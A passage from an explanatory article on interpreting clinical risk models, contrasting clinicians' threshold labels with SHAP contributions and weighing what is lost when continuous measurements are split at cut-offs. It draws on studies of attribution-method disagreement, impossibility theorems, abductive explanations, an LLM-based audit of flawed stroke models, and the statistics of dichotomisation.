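| Predict through clinical quantities (strict) | two-stage model that uses estimated cardiac output | no, but the estimated quantities do | the estimated quantity moved the score, if the estimate is right about the patient or not | update the labels |
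| Estimate clinical quantities alongside the score | Raghu and colleagues | no | the patient probably has a low cardiac output, which fits the predicted risk | update the labels |
| Check the chart separately | ejection fraction beside an ECG score; Luo's rules | no | the patient's values fit or do not fit the disease | update the labels, or search for the rules again |

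## Does the explanation show what the model actually did?

The invented patient's systolic pressure of 104 mmHg is labelled "contradicts", although it raised the log-odds by 0.48 in the original logistic model. Without that contribution, the score would have been 0.271, below the operating threshold of 0.30, and the model would not have flagged the patient. A doctor who read the labels as an account of what the model did would wrongly think the blood pressure had counted against the flag.

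### When the label and the contribution disagree

Leaving neutral values aside, a covariate can fall into any of four groups.

| Threshold label | Covariate raised the score | Covariate lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | agreement: respiratory rate of 24 | mismatch: lactate of 2.3 against an intensive-care reference |
| Contradicts | mismatch: systolic pressure of 104 | agreement: systolic pressure of 130 in another patient |

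Many mismatches are harmless. The one for blood pressure arises because the label depends on how the reading of 104 mmHg compares with the cut-off of 100, while the contribution depends on how it compares with the reference of 120. In a model whose score rises steadily as pressure falls, the two disagree for every reading between the cut-off and the reference, from 101 to 119 mmHg. If an intensive care unit used a reference of 90, they would disagree from 91 to 100 instead, where the label is "supports" but the reading lowers the score.

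A hospital could remove these mismatches by using the cut-offs as the reference. But the reference patient would then have a respiratory rate of 22, a lactate of 2 and a systolic pressure of 100, making them borderline on three measurements, with a score already at 0.254. Few doctors would have such a patient in mind. Using an average patient is not always better, since *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the average patient in a dataset may not represent typical clinical cases.

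Correlated covariates can also produce a mismatch. Suppose a model uses both systolic and mean arterial pressure, and a patient with a systolic pressure of 95 mmHg is 25 mmHg below the reference on both. The table shows two sets of coefficients the model might have learned.

| Version of the model | Systolic coefficient | Mean coefficient | Systolic contribution | Mean contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
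| A | -0.015 | -0.015 | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| B | +0.02 | -0.05 | -0.50 | +1.25 | +0.75 |

As long as the two pressures fall together, the versions give the same scores, so they can hardly be told apart from the training data. In version B, a systolic pressure that the clinicians label "supports" lowers the score by 0.50. That contribution is correct for version B, but the division of the contribution between the two pressures is close to arbitrary. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even with only one group of correlated inputs, and that attribution to whole groups avoids the problem. A single line reading "blood pressure, systolic and mean: +0.75" would be the same for both versions.

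Interactions between covariates can reverse a covariate's contribution in some patients but not others. Because adrenaline raises lactate, a model might learn that a lactate of 3 indicates less risk in a patient on an adrenaline infusion than in other patients. The lactate would still be labelled "supports" unless the panel had written an exception.

Past treatment causes the most dangerous kind of mismatch, as in the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 15% would die under ordinary care, but hospitals watch them so closely that only 6% die. A model trained on these patients' records would associate asthma with lower risk. Its predictions would be right for patients who get the same close attention. But if a hospital used the score to decide who could go home, it would send home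 patients with asthma who needed that attention to keep their risk low.

A panel of clinicians would label asthma as supporting a high risk, but the model would give it a negative contribution. That contribution would accurately reflect how the model used asthma, and a display that hid it because it looked implausible would remove the only visible sign of the problem.

A model can also be wrong. If only a handful of patients in the training data had a temperature below 36 °C and most happened to be well, the model may treat a low temperature as reassuring. This looks the same on the screen as the asthma case. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to examine the training data and ask how staff treated those patients.

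### Disagreement between methods

A comparison of labels with contributions is only as reliable as the contributions, and different methods often calculate different values for them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. It argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they measure the same quantity from the same reference. Earlier calculations gave the invented patient's blood pressure contributions of +0.48, -0.12 and -0.99, which are all correct answers to different questions.

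Explanation methods agree more easily when one covariate dominates. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients on models that used seven clinical and demographic inputs. The two methods' overall rankings of the inputs correlated at 0.94 and 0.96 in two groups of patients, and both ranked a standard memory and thinking test first. These are global rankings of a few inputs, so they do not show that the methods would agree about one patient on a ward.

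Contributions also depend on which model a hospital uses. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that made identical yes-or-no predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP contributions was below 0.5. Contributions usually agreed well between two tree-based models but often disagreed between a tree-based model and a linear one, partly because a linear model cannot represent interactions. Two models can flag the same patients by different calculations, so the disagreement need not be an error in SHAP. If a hospital replaced its sepsis model with another that flagged the same patients, the contributions might change a lot, while every threshold label would stay the same.

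Changing how data reach a model can affect the explanation, even if the model stays the same. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and then left it unchanged. Software replaced each age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the model. With three bands holding equal numbers of people, the model received an age of 67 for everyone from their mid-forties upwards.

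Across six ways of drawing the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people tested. For 45% to 94% of them, the class stayed the same but the SHAP contribution of age changed by more than the method's random variation. The ranking of the covariates changed very little. Patel points out that the model received a different age, so the new contributions describe the new input correctly. They would mislead a reader who took them to be about the person's true age.

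### Explanations compared with recorded red flags

Few studies can check an explanation against a recorded cause, but Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) did so at Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane, in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*. The hospital's system raises a red flag when an adult on a ward crosses a danger limit on a measurement such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation or respiratory rate, and it records which measurement was responsible. The researchers trained models to predict a red flag within the next eight hours. For each correct prediction, they checked whether the covariate that contributed most matched the measurement that later set off the first red flag.

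| Model and explanation method | Top covariate matched the trigger | Cases left out when an administrative covariate came top |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
| Neural network, Deep Taylor Decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

Deep Taylor Decomposition traces a neural network's output back through its layers. The administrative covariates were items such as how long the patient had been in hospital. When the researchers left those cases out, the match rose to between 75% and 80% for all three combinations.

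The comparison measures how well a contribution points to the patient's coming problem, so the lower figures do not show that the explanations were unfaithful to the model. For example, length of stay can never trigger a red flag, but the boosted trees may have relied on it. If they did, an explanation that put it first described the model correctly without helping to predict the trigger. The comparison also covers only correct predictions, so it leaves out the explanations for false alarms. If most red flags in a hospital came from one measurement, an explanation that always named that measurement would score well.

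*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on written triage cases in which the researchers had planted sentences containing clinical warning signs. In cases that the models classified correctly, about half (48% to 56%) of the words that the explanation methods ranked highest fell inside the planted sentences, compared with about 33% for a random ranking. Alarming but irrelevant words made up 12% to 19% of the top-ranked words, compared with about 25% by chance. Both the text and the warning signs were artificial, so the result does not confirm the figures from Brisbane.

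Brankovic and colleagues also measured how often the combinations of model and method agreed. In the red-flag data, the combinations gave the same top covariate for 84% of patients, the same top two for 20% and the same top three for fewer than 3%. In a second dataset, on children's readmission to hospital, the figures were 55% for the top covariate and under 1% for the top two. Agreement on the direction of a contribution was also much lower for lower-ranked covariates. In the red-flag data, SHAP on the neural network and SHAP on the boosted trees gave the same direction 99% of the time for the leading covariate, but only 58% of the time across all covariates.

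A display that puts "raised" or "lowered" beside every covariate could therefore disagree with the labels in many places where another equally good model would agree with them. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, a companion paper from the Queensland team, suggests three clinical reasons for such instability: the records lack important information, vital signs depend on one another, and some entries are wrong.

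### What contributions cannot establish

A doctor who sees "lactate: +0.78" may infer that the score would rise if the lactate rose further. This is true for a logistic model, because dividing the contribution by the difference from the reference gives the coefficient, but it can be false for more flexible models.

Suppose a model uses only lactate. It gives a patient with a lactate of 2.3 log-odds of -1.0, and the average log-odds on the ward is -2.0. SHAP contributions must add up to the difference between the two, so lactate gets +1.0. It gets the same +1.0 whether the model's score keeps rising with lactate or peaks at 2 and then falls. If the patient's lactate goes up to 3, the score rises in the first case and drops in the second.

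Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the patient's score and the reference average, and when a model is a plain sum of separate effects, each covariate's contribution must depend on its own effect alone. SHAP meets both. Suppose a user looks at a covariate's contribution and guesses whether the model has some behaviour near this patient, such as a score that rises with the covariate. If the model could be any member of a flexible class, such as neural networks, then for every way of guessing,

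$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

This is a Youden's index of zero or less, which is no better than a coin toss. The proof uses the fact that the contribution depends on the average over the reference population. Adjusting the model's scores for people far from the patient can therefore give the contribution any value, without changing the model's behaviour near the patient.

The theorem is about the worst case, and the contributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them clinical. They used the contributions to judge whether the output would rise or fall as an input increased, and whether it was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near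 the case did better on some of the tabular datasets, but not reliably. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should state exactly what they want to know and then find out by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

Another criticism is that explanations can credit covariates the prediction did not need. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs. The model outputs 1 only if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0, and changing only the first input leaves it at 0. Yet the first input has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with -0.120 for each of the others.

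Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every model that can be built from four yes-or-no inputs, apart from the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of these 65,534 models, an input that was irrelevant in this sense had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one in at least one case. This happened in only about 10% of individual predictions, and an irrelevant input ranked first in about 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives further examples for yes-or-no models with any number of inputs, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) does so for models with continuous inputs and outputs.

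Marques-Silva and Huang regard this as a fundamental flaw in Shapley values. It could also be described as a difference between two questions: whether an input is needed to guarantee a particular output, and how much it affects the model's outputs in general. The first input in their example is not needed to guarantee the output of 0, but it affects the model's outputs a good deal, because the model never outputs 1 when that input is 1. A Shapley value reflects what the model does across many combinations of values, including ones quite unlike this patient's. A doctor who takes it to mean "the flag depended on this" would be misled.

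### Values that guarantee the flag

The alternative that Marques-Silva and Huang favour is called an abductive explanation. It is a set S of the patient's covariates whose values are enough to fix the prediction, whatever values the other covariates take. If M(x) is the model's prediction for the patient x, then for every possible patient x′,

$$\text{if } x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } M(x') = M(x)$$

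The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any covariate from it would break the guarantee. One patient can have several such sets.

For example, the recoded sepsis model, which uses the clinicians' categories as inputs, flags a 71-year-old patient with a respiratory rate of at least 22 and a lactate above 2, because the patient's log-odds of -0.78 are above the operating threshold of -0.85. The patient's blood pressure and temperature are on the normal side of their cut-offs, so changing them could only raise the score. Changing either the respiratory rate or the lactate to the normal category would remove the flag, and so would an age of 67 or less. The only abductive explanation is therefore "aged 71, breathing at 22 or more, lactate above 2". It includes age even though age contributed the least of the three and had no threshold label.

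The method's weakness is clear with the original model, which takes continuous inputs. The patient's score is so close to the operating threshold that no covariate can be left free. Even a temperature of 36.3 °C instead of 37.1 would lower the score to 0.287. The abductive explanation therefore consists of all five values, including the blood pressure, which is labeled "contradicts". It is perfectly faithful, but the doctor learns from it only that the model flags patients identical to this one.

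Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use abductive explanations to test whether a model relies on findings that clinicians consider decisive. The test has four steps:

1. Clinicians name a combination of findings that would be enough for them to make the diagnosis.
2. A program selects the patients who have that combination.
3. It checks that the model gives each of them a positive prediction.
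4. It looks for a set of the patient's other values that would guarantee the same prediction without the decisive findings. If there is one, the model did not need those findings, and the case counts as misaligned.

Suppose a panel decided that a lactate above 2 with a systolic pressure of 100 or less should always lead to a flag. A 60-year-old with both findings and a normal respiratory rate and temperature scores 0.289 in the recoded model, so the model fails at step 3. Neither the threshold labels nor the contributions for the 71-year-old would have shown this.

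Sonna and Grastien had no panel, so they searched the training data for combinations that occurred only in patients with a positive diagnosis. They then tested three simple models on each of two datasets.

| Dataset | Combination treated as decisive | Patients with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 569 breast tumours | few concave points and low texture value in the cell nuclei | 180 | the best model was aligned in about 14% of cases |
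| 303 heart patients | woman, typical angina, no major vessels coloured on fluoroscopy | 37 | misaligned in under 6% of cases for the best model and about 14% for the worst |
| 1,242 survey answers on mental health | five answers together | 16 | no test, because too few people had the combination |

All the models predicted the positive class for every patient with the decisive combination, which is unsurprising because the combinations came from the models' training data. Something else was usually also enough to produce the prediction in the breast cancer models, but usually not in the heart models.

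These figures are weak evidence about clinical reasoning, because no clinician chose the combinations and the positive class appears to be the wrong one. Concave points measure how irregular a nucleus is, and irregular nuclei suggest cancer, so a rule that requires few concave points probably picks out benign tumours. The number of "positive" cases, 357, is also the number of benign tumours in this widely used dataset. The experiments show that the test can be run, but a hospital would need its own clinicians to supply the decisive findings.

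The test may also be too strict, as Sonna and Grastien acknowledge. A patient can have two sets of findings that each justify the diagnosis, and a model that recognises both will fail step 4. They propose requiring only that at least one abductive explanation contain the decisive findings. They also suggest that clinical cut-offs may have helped the heart models, since the breast cancer data were split at the median of each measurement instead. This is only a guess, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

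### A search for planted flaws

An explanation of one flag can look reasonable even when the model makes errors for other patients. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could find such faults from a clinical model's outputs alone.

The researchers used data from a large trial of stroke treatment to train eight models, four to predict death within six months and four to predict death or dependency at six months. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in every copy. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could submit invented patients and receive the log-odds for each. It audited every model three times without being told which ones had flaws.

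| Planted flaw | Effect on the model | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated subgroup | reduces the log-odds by 1.0 for patients with two or three chosen characteristics | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | makes an established risk factor appear protective, or the reverse for low values of age | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | adds or subtracts 1.0 above an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke | 24 of 24 |

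The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they knew what to look for when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had no such list, though its instructions named the three kinds of problem.

The reversed risk factors are the closest of the three to the asthma case, because in both the model gives a factor an effect that contradicts medical knowledge. An audit of this kind would probably reveal that a pneumonia model treats asthma as protective, but it could not show from the outputs that the cause was the closer care asthma patients received.

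The auditor also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find. On the models without planted flaws, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. A hospital that used such an auditor would have to check each report against the model before acting on it.

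Liu and Yang's results also show that an accurate description of a model can be wrong about patients. The auditor's descriptions explained on average 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds. From the unflawed models, the auditor also drew 601 unexpected relationships between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. The auditor had mostly described the models correctly, but much of what it described was noise they had learned from the training data.

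### Moving a covariate across its threshold

A hospital can test its threshold labels without a language model by moving one of a flagged patient's covariates just past its cut-off, leaving the rest unchanged and rerunning the clinical model. If the labels describe the direction of the model's response, the score should rise when a label changes to "supports" and fall when it changes to "contradicts". The results below are for the invented patient and the original model.

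| Covariate | Change | New label | New score (was 0.375) | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 24 to 21 | contradicts | 0.295 | disappears |
| Lactate | 2.3 to 1.9 | contradicts | 0.321 | stays |
| Systolic pressure | 104 to 99 | supports | 0.411 | stays |
| Temperature | 37.1 to 38.1 °C | supports | 0.498 | stays |

All four labels pass, including the one for blood pressure. The mismatch at the start of this section therefore came from the choice of reference, and lower pressure does raise the model's score. The test would fail in the asthma case, because adding asthma to a patient's record would lower the score.

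An explanation can pass even if the model does not use the clinicians' cut-off of 100. To check whether the model uses it, the hospital can compare the effect of crossing the cut-off with the effect of an equal change elsewhere. Lowering the systolic pressure from 101 to 99 adds 0.06 to the log-odds, and so does lowering it from 121 to 119. Since crossing 100 has no extra effect, a display should not say that the model responded to a pressure "above 100".

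Testing only one altered value can miss an effect. In a model made of decision trees, the score may jump at a lactate of 2.6 but be flat between 1.9 and 2.3, so a test comparing only those two values would miss lactate's effect. Trying several values is better and takes little computing for a single covariate. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed. Suppose the score can change no faster than the covariate, with both on comparable scales, and the hospital wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the score when the covariate moves by up to 0.05. Five randomly chosen values would detect it at least 92% of the time. Varying ten covariates together would take roughly 20,000 runs for similar reliability.

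Correlated covariates need more care. If a program lowers the systolic pressure to 99 but leaves the mean pressure unchanged, it may create a patient unlike any in the training data, and the model's response to that patient may be meaningless. Changing both together avoids this problem, but then the hospital can't tell which one the model used. The hospital should also repeat the test on many patients, because an interaction between covariates may reverse the effect in only some of them.

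If the display shows contributions from a method that samples at random, such as LIME, the hospital should first run the explanation several times on the same patient's unaltered data to see how much the contributions vary by chance. In Patel's experiment, grouping ages into bands changed LIME's contribution for age by more than this random variation in only two of six conditions. Someone who compared only one run before the banding with one run after it could have mistaken chance for an effect of the banding.

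## What is lost when a measurement is reduced to above or below a threshold?

A threshold label records only which side of the cut-off a measurement falls on. When developers recode the measurement before training, the model also receives only that label. The table compares the original sepsis model with the recoded one for four invented patients, who differ from the reference patient only in lactate.

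| Lactate (mmol/L) | Above 2? | Score, original model | Score, recoded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 1.9 | no | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| 2.1 | yes | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| 6.0 | yes | 50.0% | 10.9% |

The original model gives nearly the same score to the patients with lactates of 1.9 and 2.1, and flags the patient at 6.0. The recoded model gives the patient at 2.1 more than twice the score of the patient at 1.9, but gives the patient at 6.0 the same score as the patient at 2.1, so the patient with the worst lactate gets no flag. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) describes the same effect with four people on a scale. After a split, the two people nearest the cut-off count as different, and each counts as equal to someone further away on the same side.

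A split can also hide the shape of a relationship. Lopez-Ayala, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with continuous variables and modelling non-linear associations in healthcare data*, show this with the records of 501 patients admitted with acute meningitis between 1969 and 1980. Their models distinguish bacterial from viral meningitis, partly by the glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. In the model that split each continuous covariate at its median (62 mg/dL for glucose), a patient with a glucose of 61 had 5.5 times the odds of bacterial meningitis of an otherwise similar patient at 62, but the same odds as one at 10. When they fitted a flexible curve for glucose instead, the odds were lowest at about 75 mg/dL and then rose again, which the split model could not show because it puts everyone above 62 in one group.

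### How much information a split discards

Statisticians have a standard figure for the loss. Suppose a covariate and an outcome both follow normal distributions and have a straight-line relationship with correlation r. If a cut-off puts a share p of patients above it and q = 1 - p below it, the correlation after the split is

$$r_{\text{split}} = r \times \frac{h}{\sqrt{pq}}$$

where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. At the median, h is 0.399 and √(pq) is 0.5, so the correlation falls to 0.798 of its original size. The square of the correlation, which is the share of the outcome's variation that the covariate accounts for, falls to 2/π of its original size, or 64%. As Altman and Royston (2006) put it in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, splitting at the median costs as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. In a simulated sample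 of 50 people, MacCallum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.03) before a median split and 0.21 (p = 0.15) after it.

Clinical cut-offs seldom fall at the median, and the loss grows as the cut-off moves away from it. By the same formula, a cut-off that only 20% of patients exceed keeps 49% of the information, and one that 10% exceed keeps 34%. A median split also keeps less information when the measurement is skewed. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) gives 48% for a covariate with an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones. Lactate has a similar tail, so 64% is probably too high for it.

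The assumption of a straight line matters most. If the risk jumped at 2 mmol/L and was flat on either side, splitting there would lose no information about risk. Lopez-Ayala and colleagues consider such jumps rare in nature.

The 64% describes how well a study can detect an effect across many patients, not a 36% loss in a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016) measured how thresholds affect predictions. They built models that predict hip fracture within ten years from women's general-practice records, trained them on women in England and tested them on 61,563 women in Scotland. Age and body mass index were the continuous covariates. The c-index in the table is roughly the chance that, of two women, the model gives the higher risk to the one who has a fracture first, so 0.5 is no better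 than guessing. The middle column extends the 2/π calculation to more groups of equal size.

| How the covariates enter the model | Information kept (normal covariate, linear effect) | c-index for hip fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 64% | 0.786 |
| Three groups | 79% | 0.839 |
| Four groups | 86% | 0.863 |
| Five groups | 90% | 0.875 |
| Continuous, straight line | 100% | 0.888 |

Most of the loss came from age, since splitting age alone reduced the c-index to 0.798. It would therefore help a panel to find out which covariates its model relies on most before agreeing to recode them.

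Searching the data for the best cut-off did not help. When the training sample contained only 25 fractures, the search produced a c-index of 0.857 in the training data but 0.763 in Scotland, about the same as a split at the median. The search had fitted the cut-offs to chance patterns in the training data. Clinicians avoid this problem by setting cut-offs without fitting them to that data, but their cut-offs can still be statistically poor choices.

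Splitting remains common despite decades of such warnings. The review *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* found that 67 of 118 studies had categorised at least one continuous covariate, and 56 of those 67 gave no reason.

### Noise near the cut-off

Suppose a patient's true lactate is 2.1 mmol/L, the threshold is 2.0, and repeat readings are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 31% of readings would be at or below the threshold, which would change the patient's label. Two readings in quick succession would give different labels 43% of the time, even though the patient had not changed. If the analyser rounds to one decimal place, a reading of 2.04 also appears as 2.0, and the share of readings that change the label rises from 31% to 40%.

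Noise is less likely to put the invented patient from the earlier sections on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the true value is 2.3, only 7% of readings fall at or below 2.0. Any of those readings takes 0.90 off the log-odds in the recoded model and removes the flag, whereas in the original model the flag disappears only if the reading falls to about 1.7, which would happen roughly once in 400 readings. The operating threshold is also a cut-off, so in either model noise could add or remove the flag for a patient whose score is almost exactly 0.30.

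Royston and colleagues argue that splitting an imprecise measurement into "high" and "low" reduces its correlation with the true value. They therefore reject some researchers' claim that the label is more reliable than the number. The label is steadier for most patients, but it stays the same both when a reading varies between 5.1 and 5.3 and when it really rises from 2.5 to 6, because these values are all on the same side of the cut-off. Near the cut-off, a trivial error can reverse the label.

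### A stroke model with guideline cut-offs

Clinicians may still find thresholded measurements easier to use. For their August 2026 workshop paper, *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds*, Zihni, Cisek and colleagues began with a study of 12 stroke clinicians, who looked at SHAP explanations for individual patients and used a what-if tool to change a patient's values. Eight said that continuous blood pressure, cholesterol and glucose added unnecessary detail and made the model harder to understand. Small changes to these values visibly altered the SHAP contributions, and the clinicians saw no medical meaning in that because they think in guideline ranges. Six suggested training a second model with clinical cut-offs alongside the existing one.

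Zihni and colleagues then tested how much the cut-offs would worsen predictions. They took 3,017 patients from a European stroke registry and predicted who would be dead or dependent on others after 90 days. They divided the patients by treatment and trained two versions of a boosted-tree model for each group, one with the measurements as numbers and one with them as categories. The cut-offs for blood pressure, glucose and cholesterol came from American stroke guidelines, and those for age and stroke severity came from earlier studies. For example, the age categories were under 65, 65 to 79, and 80 or over. Some cut-offs varied with treatment. The top category of systolic pressure began at 220 mmHg for patients who had received no treatment to reopen their blocked artery and at 180 mmHg for the rest.

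The table gives results averaged over 50 random splits of each group into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Sensitivity here refers to patients with a poor outcome.

| Treatment | Patients | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, categories | Sensitivity, numbers | Sensitivity, categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to reopen the artery | 512 | 0.820 | 0.802 | 51.4% | 49.1% |
| Clot-dissolving drug | 1,981 | 0.807 | 0.785 | 38.6% | 32.4% |
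| Mechanical clot removal, with or without the drug | 524 | 0.812 | 0.797 | 62.3% | 63.3% |

Only the differences in the middle row were statistically significant. In that group, the categorised model would find about 32 of every 100 patients who had a poor outcome, while the model that kept measurements as numbers would find 39. Specificity differed little, at 94.5% for the categorised model and 93.8% for the other.

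Zihni and colleagues describe the two versions as statistically equivalent in the other two groups, but their test does not show this. A non-significant difference means that the data did not rule out zero, and they may not have ruled out a harmful loss either. The area under the curve fell by 0.018 and 0.015 in those groups, not much less than the significant fall of 0.022 in a group almost four times as large. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable loss beforehand, say 0.01, and show that the true loss was probably smaller. The 50 splits also reuse the same patients, so all the results, including the significant one, rest on less independent evidence than 50 separate samples would provide.

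How much is lost may also depend on where the category boundaries fall. In the group that received the clot-dissolving drug, the median systolic pressure was 160 mmHg and the middle half of patients spanned 33 mmHg, so most of them would fall in the band from 110 to 180 mmHg. The model could then make almost no use of blood pressure to distinguish between these patients. Because the researchers recoded every eligible measurement at once, their results do not show which change caused the loss.

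Recoding also changed which covariates ranked highest in the explanations. Age and stroke severity were among the leading covariates in all six models, but glucose dropped out of the top ranks when it became a category, while diagnoses of diabetes and abnormal blood fats rose. This may be because a diabetes diagnosis carries some of the information that the glucose categories discarded. A clinician who asked for simpler glucose values might therefore see glucose less often in the explanations.

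It is not yet known whether clinicians would prefer the result. The 12 clinicians had judged an earlier model that used continuous values. Zihni and colleagues used the categorised models to produce explanations for some individual patients, but clinicians had not evaluated them when the paper appeared.

### Risk jumps that treatment creates

Although jumps in risk are rare in physiology, hospitals can create them by treating patients on one side of a round number differently from those on the other. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises gradually with creatinine, a marker of kidney function, from 20% at 2.9 mg/dL to 21% at 3.1. If staff give patients at or above 3.0 a treatment that cuts the risk by a third, the hospital's records will show a risk of 20% just below the cut-off and 14% just above it. A model trained on those records will predict a lower risk for patients just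 above 3.0 than for those just below.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in records of pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s and in three sets of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. They trained explainable boosting machines to predict death because these models have a separate curve for each covariate, which makes any jump visible. A program then compared how well the curve fitted the data with and without each possible jump, and searched for places where the risk stopped rising and began to fall.

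In all three intensive-care datasets, the risk of death rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range, but began to fall at 150 mEq/L. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, although their sodium was much further from normal. In the most recent dataset, the risk from creatinine was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and lower above that range. Treatment records from that dataset are consistent with care explaining both patterns. Staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above 150, and their use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6.

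Other jumps are harder to interpret. Among the pneumonia patients, risk rose abruptly when systolic pressure fell below 80 mmHg, although a helpful treatment begun at that threshold should have lowered it. In the intensive-care data, a rise in risk at age 80 persisted through all three periods, while jumps at 50, 55 and 60 faded. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent jumps may reflect sparse data, and that only prospective studies could establish that treatment thresholds cause the jumps.

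The sodium pattern would produce the same kind of mismatch as the asthma case in a display with threshold labels. The display would label a sodium of 158 as supporting a high risk of death, while the model predicted a lower risk at 158 than at 150. The pattern also complicates the test of moving a covariate across its cut-off. If the score changes more at the clinicians' cut-off than elsewhere, the model responds to that number, but it may have learned to do so from the hospital's treatment habits rather than from the disease.

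Recoding could make this problem harder to see. If sodium were reduced to "above 145", a model would average the patients at 150 with those at 158, and the category might still raise the score. The label and the contribution would then agree, and nobody looking at the model would see that the most severe cases had appeared safer because of the care they received.

### Gentler ways to use a cut-off

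Using more categories reduces the loss. In the hip-fracture study, five groups recovered 87% of what the model had lost by using two. Altman and Royston say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, a survey of research practice, notes that for normally distributed data, larger groups in the centre are more efficient than equal groups. With three groups, putting the middle 46% of patients together instead of the middle third raises the information kept from 79% to 81%.

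Each extra cut-off puts more patients' readings close to a boundary, though crossing it usually makes a smaller difference. It also adds a coefficient for the model to estimate. Lopez-Ayala and colleagues point out that six categories require five coefficients, while a flexible curve like the one they fitted to glucose needs only two and usually describes the relationship better. Clinicians would also have to justify every new cut-off. A curve is therefore normally the better choice for the model, and extra categories make most sense in the on-screen display.

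A graded label removes the jump. In fuzzy logic, a value can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. For raised lactate, a panel might choose

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 1.5 \\ (x - 1.5)/2.5 & 1.5 < x < 4 \\ 1 & x \ge 4 \end{cases}$$

A lactate of 1.9 then gets a grade of 0.16, 2.1 gets 0.24, and the invented patient's 2.3 gets 0.32. A measurement error of 0.2 changes the grade by at most 0.08. With a single cut-off, the same error could reverse the label. The panel still has to choose two numbers, but neither matters as much as a single cut-off would. If developers give the model the grade as an input, the model can also distinguish 2.1 from 3.5, but it still can't distinguish 4 from 9.

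A doctor could easily mistake the grade of 0.32 for the chance of sepsis or the covariate's contribution to the score. The grade expresses doubt about where "raised" begins, which is different from doubt about the reading. With a measurement error of 0.2, and no prior reason to expect one true value over another, a patient with a reading of 2.3 has a 93% chance of a true lactate above 2. The doctor can therefore be fairly sure that the lactate is above the cut-off and still regard it as only slightly raised. A shaded bar or words such as "slightly raised" would probably cause less confusion than a decimal.

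Showing the distance from the cut-off is simpler. A doctor can see that "lactate 2.3, 0.3 above the cut-off" is marginal and that "lactate 6.0, 4.0 above" is not. Distances are hard to compare between covariates because the units differ, as with 4 mmHg of blood pressure and 4 mmol/L of lactate. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation of the measurement error puts them on a common scale, which shows how likely a repeat test is to change the label but not how ill the patient is. The invented patient's lactate is 1.5 standard deviations above its cut-off on that scale.

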